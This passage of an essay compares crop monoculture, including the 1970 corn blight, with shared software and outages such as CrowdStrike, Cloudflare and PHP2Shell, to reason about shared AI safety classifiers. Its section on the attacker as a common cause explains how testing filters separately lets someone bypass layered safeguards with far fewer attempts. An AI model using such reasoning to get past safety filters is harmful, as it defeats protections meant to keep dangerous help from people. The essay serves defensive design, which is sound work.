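Iowa's farmers had already had a similar problem with oats. Browning (1974), in *Diversity*, recounts that new varieties descended from the oat Victoria came out in 1942 and soon covered 98% of the state's 5.3 million acres of oats. Breeders had chosen them for resistance to known diseases, including crown rust. A new disease, Victoria blight, then attacked them with a toxin that harmed only Victoria's descendants, much as T-toxin later harmed only corn with Texas cytoplasm. Within a year, farmers switched almost completely to descendants of another oat, Bond, and new races of rust overcame those too. Browning believes corn breeders could have avoided the 1970 epidemic if they had learned from the oats.

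The first warning about Texas cytoplasm itself came from the Philippines. Two breeders there reported in 1962 and 1965 that the blight was badly damaging hybrids with this cytoplasm. In Illinois in 1963, Hooker tested the same inbred lines with and without Texas cytoplasm and found no difference. But he did not have race T, so he was testing the corn against the old strain. He never published the result. Don Duvick of the seed company Pioneer also looked into the report. He knew of no such difference in the United States and suggested that the Philippine environment had weakened the plants.

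A clearer warning came from Wisconsin in 1968, when a different disease, yellow leaf blight, broke out. The University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) includes plant pathologist Gayle Worf's account of planting, with a colleague, inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm. Those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant. That autumn Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The main distributor of inbred seed asked him, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" One company, Funk Brothers, switched back around then, after noticing that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable. In October 1970, when its competitors had little resistant seed to sell, it raised the price of its new hybrid by 17%.

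Hooker isolated race T from an Illinois field in September 1969, but by then the seed for 1970 was already in storage.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) rejects the usual view that breeders made a terrible mistake, and calls the epidemic unusual and unlucky. Balint-Kurti and Pataky have a point, because cytoplasm almost never affects how a plant responds to disease, and the breeders who checked the Philippine reports found nothing. But by the end of 1968, the industry had direct evidence that Texas cytoplasm made corn more susceptible to one disease. It could have moved part of the crop back to normal cytoplasm without knowing that race T was coming.

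Hooker's test, like the years of expert attacks on cryptography, covered only the threats available at the time.

### Two years to replace it

The seed companies already had a replacement, because they still had lines with normal cytoplasm and knew how to remove tassels by hand. But they didn't have enough seed, which takes a season to grow. Several companies grew extra seed over the winter in Hawaii, Mexico and Argentina, but according to Doyle, the new seed available in the spring of 1971 could plant only about 23% of the crop. Shike's figure is about half, including partly resistant seed. Some farmers paid two or three times the normal price on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload. Companies also sold new resistant hybrids without the long trials they normally ran first.

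The companies sent much of the resistant seed to the South to slow the blight's spread north, and sold susceptible seed in cooler, drier states. Midwestern farmers got blends that were supposedly half resistant. Losses in 1971 were small, but Bauer attributes this mostly to cool, dry weather in July and August. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone.

### Evidence that mixing works

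If susceptible plants stand among resistant ones, many of the fungus's spores land where they can't grow. As an invented example, suppose each infected plant in a uniform field infects four others. If only one plant in five is susceptible, each infected plant will infect 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak will die out. If half are susceptible, each will infect two, so the disease will still spread, but more slowly. This may be why the half-and-half blends of 1971 disappointed some farmers, including one who said he couldn't find the half of his plants that were supposed to be free of blight.

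Browning's group at Iowa State University began testing mixtures of oats in 1954 and found much less rust on susceptible plants in a mixed stand than in a pure one. They then bred "multilines", mixtures of nearly identical oats that differ in their genes for rust resistance, and measured the rust by trapping spores downwind of each plot. Four multilines did about as well as a resistant variety. Farmers later grew multilines on more than half a million acres a year. The multilines also held up in a trial in Texas, where the rust season is longer and more severe.

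*Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) describes the best-known trial, in which thousands of farmers in Yunnan, in south-west China, planted single rows of sticky rice between several rows of hybrid rice. Sticky rice sells for more but is very susceptible to a fungal disease called blast, which the hybrids resist better. By 1999, the second year, the trial covered 3,342 hectares. Sticky rice planted this way yielded 89% more than sticky rice grown alone, and its blast was 94% less severe. By the end of the trial, the farmers no longer sprayed against blast.

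Those figures apply only to the sticky rice, which filled a small part of each field. Counting both kinds of rice, a farmer would have needed about 1.18 hectares of separate fields to match one hectare of the mixture. The gain is usually smaller. Across 91 studies covering many crops and places, Reiss and Drinkwater (2018) found in *Cultivar Mixtures* that mixtures yielded on average 2.2% more than their components grown alone, with larger gains where disease was a problem. Yunnan had severe disease and a resistant variety to plant beside the susceptible one, which are the best conditions for mixing.

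### Whether variety would have prevented the potato famine

The Irish famine of the 1840s is a weak example of what planting more varieties could have achieved, though people often cite it as the classic case of monoculture because the poor depended heavily on one kind of potato, the Lumper. The National Research Council classes the potato blight with epidemics in which a disease reached a region where the crop had developed without it. Europe's farmers had had no reason to select potatoes for blight resistance. In 1845 the disease also ruined harvests in Belgium and the Netherlands, where farmers did not rely on the Lumper. Some varieties suffered less than others, so a wider choice might have saved part of the Irish crop, but probably not enough to prevent a famine.

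Breeders later found genes that gave strong resistance to blight, but new races of the disease overcame at least some of the varieties that carried them.

Ireland's reliance on a single food was more dangerous than its reliance on a single variety of potato. Sidik points out in *next pandemic could strike crops not people* that the American blight of 1970 destroyed more calories than the Irish one. Nobody starved, because the United States had stored corn from earlier years and could feed other grains to its livestock. Doyle cites the biologist Garrison Wilkes, who thought a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn. The famine is therefore better evidence for having something else to fall back on than for mixing varieties of the same thing. For a hospital that depends on AI, the equivalent would be being able to work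 without it for a time.

### Why farmers still plant uniform crops

Uniform crops yield more and are easier to handle. About half of the rise in American yields of four major crops over several decades came from better varieties, which breeders mostly produce by crossing their best lines with each other. Machines work best on plants of the same height that ripen together, and food processors want a consistent product, which makes wheat mixtures a particular problem for them.

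Even an accurate warning may not change what farmers plant. The 1972 report identified dry beans as dangerously uniform. One of its contributors, Adams, then compared varieties on 36 traits, combined the results with the area each covered, and predicted in 1977 that pinto beans faced the highest risk. Rust struck the two most exposed states, Colorado and Wyoming, in 1981 and 1982, and cut yields in the region by 25 to 50%. Most growers had kept planting susceptible varieties until then, and years later those varieties still covered 40% of the pinto bean land in parts of the region. The Council observes that farmers generally don't worry about vulnerability until it affects production, and that they rely on breeders for replacement varieties.

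In rich countries, breeders can often supply a replacement variety. A successful variety stays in wide use for only about seven years. Breeders also watch for new diseases, keep many nearly finished varieties in reserve, and can bring in material from abroad. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* reports Duvick's 1981 survey, in which only 5% of corn breeders considered genetic vulnerability a major problem for their crop. The six most popular inbred lines' share of the corn area had fallen from 71% in 1969 to 43% in 1980. However, many hybrids with different names still came from closely related lines, so the crop was less diverse than it appeared in catalogues.

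Changing one resistance gene at a time can also fail. The International Rice Research Institute released rice varieties in Asia with a new gene each time the brown planthopper, an insect pest, overcame the last one, but the planthopper kept adapting. Indonesia made better progress by rotating varieties, monitoring the pest and coordinating planting dates.

Another method, "pyramiding", puts several resistance genes into one variety. Suppose that one insect in a million can overcome gene A and, independently, one in a million can overcome gene B. If breeders release the genes one after the other, the pest population only has to overcome one gene at a time, and one insect in a million can already do that. If they release both together, only one insect in a trillion can overcome both. An AI developer that keeps a new classifier in reserve until attackers have beaten the old one is like the rice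 breeders who released one gene at a time. Running both classifiers from the start would be safer, as long as no single trick defeats both.

Seed banks preserve older and wilder varieties as a further reserve. Breeders use them reluctantly because the records are often poor and it takes many generations of crossing to move one useful gene into a modern variety without unwanted ones. Seed banks can therefore supply future replacements, while normal-cytoplasm corn was much closer to being ready to use. An AI developer's reserve monitor should also be ready to use.

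### How far the comparison with safety tools holds

The comparison works best for hidden shared parts. Competing seed companies sold different hybrids, but they had all adopted the same shortcut, and hardly anyone connected it with disease. Safety tools from different suppliers could likewise share a base model or a training dataset. An auditor would have to ask about components that nobody regards as part of a safeguard.

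Attackers also adapt to the most common target, as pests do. In a field of one variety, the plants share the same genes, so a pest that overcomes one plant can spread to the rest. Similarly, a trick that beats a shared classifier can work against every developer that uses it.

The evidence for mixing crop varieties applies less well to AI. In a mixed field, a spore that lands on a resistant plant is lost, so resistant plants protect their neighbours. A person blocked by one AI company can try another, so mixing safety tools across the industry would not protect the weakest company the way the hybrid rice protected the sticky rice. Layers within a single stack are more like several resistance genes bred into one plant, because an attacker has to beat all of them.

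Crop losses also add up field by field, and a country can cover a bad year from its food reserves, but no reserve can make up for the harm if an AI system helps someone make a pathogen.

Software is much faster to repair than a crop. Corn growers needed about two years, whereas Ethereum's developers once shipped a fix within 70 minutes of confirming a bug. Shared tools are safer than shared seed in this respect, as long as someone notices the fault, knows how to fix it and can get every user to install the fix. Retraining a classifier takes longer than correcting a line of code, though, and even a quick repair comes too late if someone has received dangerous instructions.

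Safety tools also face faster attackers than corn did. Race T arose by chance and needed warm, damp weather to spread, while people who attack AI systems look for weaknesses on purpose and can try thousands of requests in a day. A widely shared classifier may therefore not get the decade or so of trouble-free use that Texas cytoplasm had.

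## What shared security software did for attackers and defenders

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven computer security experts, applied the farmers' argument to Microsoft. It warned that nearly all personal computers ran Windows and so had the same vulnerabilities. A trade group of Microsoft's competitors published the report, though the experts said the views were their own. The security company @stake fired Geer, its chief technology officer, saying he had not obtained its approval.

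The concern about shared software was worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone's help. An infected computer tries other addresses on the network and infects any machine that has the right flaw, and that machine then does the same. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, gives two reasons why worms are a greater risk to a common product than to a rare one. Attackers prefer the common product because they can infect more machines, and each attempt to spread is more likely to find a vulnerable machine. The blog calls the extra risk the "monoculture penalty".

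Geer and colleagues wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, they also asked for Microsoft to publish certain specifications, which would help rivals make compatible products. LWN (2003), a Linux news site, mentions another proposal, to make Microsoft offer Office on Linux and other systems. Geer and colleagues also suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry, a limit on market share like the thresholds that Ethereum's developers watch.

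### Replies to the monoculture argument

One reply was that there were too few operating systems to choose from. Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organisation used ten systems with no code in common, one flaw would endanger only about a tenth of its machines. But he thought it almost impossible to find more than three, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". A company choosing a safety classifier has a similar problem if most available products run on a few underlying models.

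Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later raised several objections himself. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. It also argues that two systems are little better than one, since diversity in crops comes from hundreds of varieties. Schneier also pointed out that an intruder needs only one way into a network, so a second system can add a weak point. This last objection doesn't apply to a safety stack, where an attacker has to get past each layer in turn.

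In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) distinguished attacks by what they exploit. A monoculture helps against attacks on badly configured computers, because experts can work out safe settings once and apply them everywhere. Diversity helps against attacks that exploit mistakes in the software. Neither helps much against attacks that abuse trust, such as logging in with a stolen password, which works whatever software checks it. As defenders stop one kind of attack, attackers move to another, so the value of diversity changes over time.

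Birman and Schneider therefore recommended a monoculture with automated diversity, in which everyone runs the same program but the computer rearranges each copy at random. Modern operating systems do this by loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. An attacker who finds the right memory address on one machine has to search again on the next, while the maker still has only one program to test and repair.

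Developers could do something similar with a shared classifier by each fine-tuning their own copy with different random choices and some private examples. Work by Cohen and colleagues on training with shared data suggests this would help with mistakes that come from chance in training, but not with kinds of attack that are missing from everyone's data.

### How many flaws two systems share

*OS diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) measured how much operating systems differ from one another. The study concerned services that run on several computers at once and keep giving correct answers even if an intruder controls one of them. Such a service is no safer with four computers than with one if the same flaw lets the intruder into all four.

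The researchers used about 15 years of entries from the US National Vulnerability Database to count the flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems. They then excluded flaws in bundled applications, which a careful operator can leave out, and flaws that an attacker can use only from inside the machine. This cut the number of shared flaws by 56% on average. More than half of the 55 possible pairs of systems then had at most one flaw in common over the whole period. Closely related systems, such as two versions of Windows, shared many more.

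*On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, by Han, Gao and Deng, reached a similar conclusion about applications, using vulnerabilities published in 2007. Most products that did the same job either did not have the same vulnerability or could not be compromised by the same attack.

These results are more encouraging than those for separately written programs or AI models, partly because the studies measure different things. Knight and Leveson's programmers all solved the same narrow problem and made mistakes on the same hard cases. Operating systems contain millions of lines of code, so two teams can make mistakes in quite different places. The database also records only flaws that people have found and reported. Two AI monitors that judge the same text are probably more like Knight and Leveson's programs than like two operating systems.

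### Several antivirus engines and their false alarms

Antivirus software is a closer comparison because it also has to recognise harmful things its makers may not have seen before. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues tested 32 antivirus engines on 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers had collected over 178 days. They submitted the samples through VirusTotal, a service that runs many engines on the same file, and recorded how detection changed over time.

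Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Diversity for Security* that this first analysis suggested significant gains from using more than one engine. They then studied larger groups of engines and how much a second engine shortens the time new malware goes undetected. An engine that misses a sample on Monday may catch it on Thursday, after an update. If a second engine is updated to catch it on Tuesday, a computer running both is at risk for one day instead of three.

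Every sample in the study was malware, so the study could not measure false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the rule for combining the engines' results. Suppose a company uses three engines to scan 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Each engine misses 10% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, and the engines' mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for blocking a file | Malicious files missed | Harmless files blocked |
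|---|---|---|
| One engine alone | 10 | 100 |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.1 | 299 |
| At least two flag it | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| All three flag it | 27 | Practically none |

Requiring two of the three engines to agree improves both figures, which adjusting a single engine's sensitivity is unlikely to do. But an attacker then has to get past only two engines instead of three. The advantage also shrinks if the engines make the same mistakes.

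### The attacker as a common cause

Unlike machine faults, attackers also choose their targets. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that the probability theory developed for accidents still applies to security, since defenders are uncertain about what attackers will do. They also discuss how far defenders can treat layers of defence as independent. Independence is harder to assume against an intelligent attacker, because one person can defeat several layers that have nothing else in common.

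Suppose two filters work differently, and each lets through one in 1,000 rewordings of a dangerous request. Someone who tries rewordings at random and learns only whether a request got past both filters will need about a million attempts. Someone who can test the filters separately needs about 1,000 attempts to find a trick that beats the first and another 1,000 for the second, or about 2,000 in total if both tricks fit into one message. Separate testing removes most of the protection, even though the filters are as independent as before.

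Developers can make this harder by not revealing which layer blocked a request, and by keeping at least one layer private.

An attacker can also choose when to exploit flaws. Five developers may have five unrelated flaws that would otherwise have surfaced years apart. An attacker who collects three of them and uses them on the same day can make three developers fail at once, which independent accidents would very rarely do.

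### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Security software can also cause damage itself. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of attack. It runs deep inside the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine. CrowdStrike often sends the sensor small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the update that caused the outage to 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024.

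The sensor's checking program was built for rules of a certain kind that used 20 pieces of information, but their definition allowed 21. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the program never read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value, the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. SecurityWeek lists the failures that let this happen: the tool that validated updates did not match the program that used them, the program could read outside its memory, and nobody had run a test that would have shown the problem.

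A faulty CrowdStrike file sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and macOS computers did not use the file and kept working. An organisation with a mix of systems therefore lost only some of its computers.

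The fault spread at once because CrowdStrike sent such files to every customer at the same time. Customers could delay installing new versions of the sensor until others had tried them, but they could not delay these smaller files.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but those that crashed at startup usually couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Someone often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, nearly 11 days later. The number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

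CrowdStrike promised afterwards to release these files in stages, starting with a small "canary" group, and to give customers more control over when they receive them. Staging would have prevented most of the crashes, because they were immediate and obvious. If the first group had been one computer in 1,000, about 8,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8 million.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

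Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and offers a tool that estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The tool's machine learning model needs a file listing the features it uses. Bots change their behaviour quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that the company's software reads. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained that the software failed because the file exceeded its size limit (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). Websites began returning errors at about 11:30 UTC, and ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, saw a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it follows fail within minutes.

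Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some of the files were good and the network kept recovering and failing again. This led the engineers to wrongly suspect an attack. A summary of Prince's report, *Cloudflare Incident* (2025), puts the main recovery at 14:30 and full recovery at 17:06, about five and a half hours after the errors began. Customers didn't have to repair anything, because Cloudflare runs the software on its own machines.

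Cloudflare was replacing the program that handles its traffic, and some customers were still on the old one. The old program did not crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. The two programs failed in different ways because both relied on the same bad file.

A short trial of each new file on a few machines would have caught the crash. But ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the first change in stages, but Cloudflare didn't do this for every kind of change. The second went through a system that reached every machine within seconds, and it triggered an old bug that disrupted about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. This time only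 the old program failed, so customers who had already moved to the new one were unaffected.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language rather than a security tool, but it runs behind roughly 70% of websites, so it shows what can happen when widely used software has a flaw. Two flaws made public in October 2026, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

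PHP's developers had planned to announce the flaws and the fix together at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but the details leaked (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). According to company statements collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon found that someone had tried an attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix. On 21 October it also found several sample attack programs, the earliest from about 02:00 UTC. It could not tell whether any of the attempts it had seen would have worked on real systems. Some website owners took their sites offline while they waited for the fix.

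Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, found that mass attacks began shortly after the fix was released. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, put the number of attempts in the millions by the next day. Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

PHP's developers made one fix for everybody, but each website or hosting company had to install it. DreamHost, a hosting company, updated its entire network. *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Wiz, reports that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% within a week, while the number of organisations with at least one such machine fell by only 48%. Some of the decline came from owners taking machines offline and from variation in Wiz's scans.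 PHP's developers did not issue fixes for some older versions that people still use.

Alspach's later *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* quotes Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security, who expected small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most because they have little money for security. Some organisations may not have known they were using PHP. Cisco and Oracle found it in their own products, including network equipment and backup software, much as farmers found Texas cytoplasm in hybrids from competing companies.

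The damage was smaller than many people feared, and by 27 October researchers had seen no mass exploitation. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded successful break-ins on decoy servers on 24 October, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed two days later that attackers were using the flaws. Palo Alto Networks linked a breach at a European government agency to PHP2Shell and then withdrew the claim. In the most serious case, the security company Dream found 25 servers under attackers' control, some in a network connected to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

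Quick repair was probably only part of the reason. The attack needed several requests in a row to reach the same process on the server, which is difficult on a busy website. In the attempts that Shriki and colleagues captured, the newer attack tool also failed to find the memory addresses it needed. Automated diversity of the kind Birman and Schneider recommended may therefore have protected many servers running the same vulnerable program. But Wiz knew of private versions of the attack that worked against a variety of targets, so this protection was incomplete.

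### How fast faults and repairs travelled

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Cloudflare, 2025 | PHP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the fault reached users | One update to all customers | A file sent to the whole network | Already installed |
| Time before the central repair | 78 minutes | About 3 hours | 4 days after the first known attack attempt |
| Who had to act | Often someone at each crashed computer | Cloudflare | Each website or its host |
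| State of the repair | About 99% online after 11 days | Complete after 5½ hours | About half of affected organisations still exposed after a week |

A shared AI classifier could resemble any of these. If one company ran it for everyone as an online service, a bad update would reach all developers within minutes, but so would the correction. If each developer downloaded its own copy, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, a bad update would spread slowly, but an original flaw might remain in some copies for years, as happened with PHP.

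Developers that share a classifier also have to decide what to do if it stops working. They can answer requests without it, which is dangerous, or stop answering, which spreads the outage to their customers. If they kept a simple filter of their own as a backup, they could switch to that instead.

### What staged updates can do for a common stack

Staged updates give a common tool some of the benefits of diversity, because for a time some users run the new version and others the old one. Most users never receive a faulty new version, but they also wait longer for a good one.

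A simple calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an update is faulty and h the chance that an attacker breaks into a given machine while it waits. Assume that a crash is as bad as a break-in and that the first group always reveals a fault. Releasing an update to N machines at once causes N × p crashes on average. If a share f gets the update first, the average harm is

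N × f × p + N × (1 − f) × h

where the first term counts crashes in the first group and the second counts break-ins among the machines that wait. This is smaller than N × p whenever p is greater than h, whatever the size of the first group. So if one update in 1,000 is faulty, staging pays as long as attackers break into fewer than one in 1,000 of the waiting machines. Routine updates easily pass this test if the wait is an hour or two. An emergency repair for a flaw that attackers are already using may not, which is why PHP's developers were right to offer their fix to everyone at once.

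It is doubtful that the first group to receive an update would reveal a fault in an AI safeguard. A crash is obvious, and so is a classifier that blocks everyone, but a classifier that has started to miss attacks seems to work normally. Suppose a shared classifier handles 10 million requests a day, and one in a million is dangerous. A first group with 1% of the traffic would receive a dangerous request about once every ten days. If the update raised the share of attacks that the classifier missed from 10% to 20%, it could take years to notice.

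Developers would have to test for this with stored attacks. On 1,000 of them, the old version would miss about 100 and the new one about 200, a difference too large to be chance. They could also run both versions on live requests for a while and send any requests with differing results to human reviewers. Both methods work best for kinds of attack that someone has already seen or that at least one version detects.

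A flaw that is in both the old and new versions gets through every stage. The PHP flaws were like this, and so was the weakness in Texas cytoplasm, which farmers had adopted gradually over years without any sign of trouble. Staging can replace separate tools as protection against a bad update, but a common stack still needs a layer built on something else to protect against a hidden flaw.
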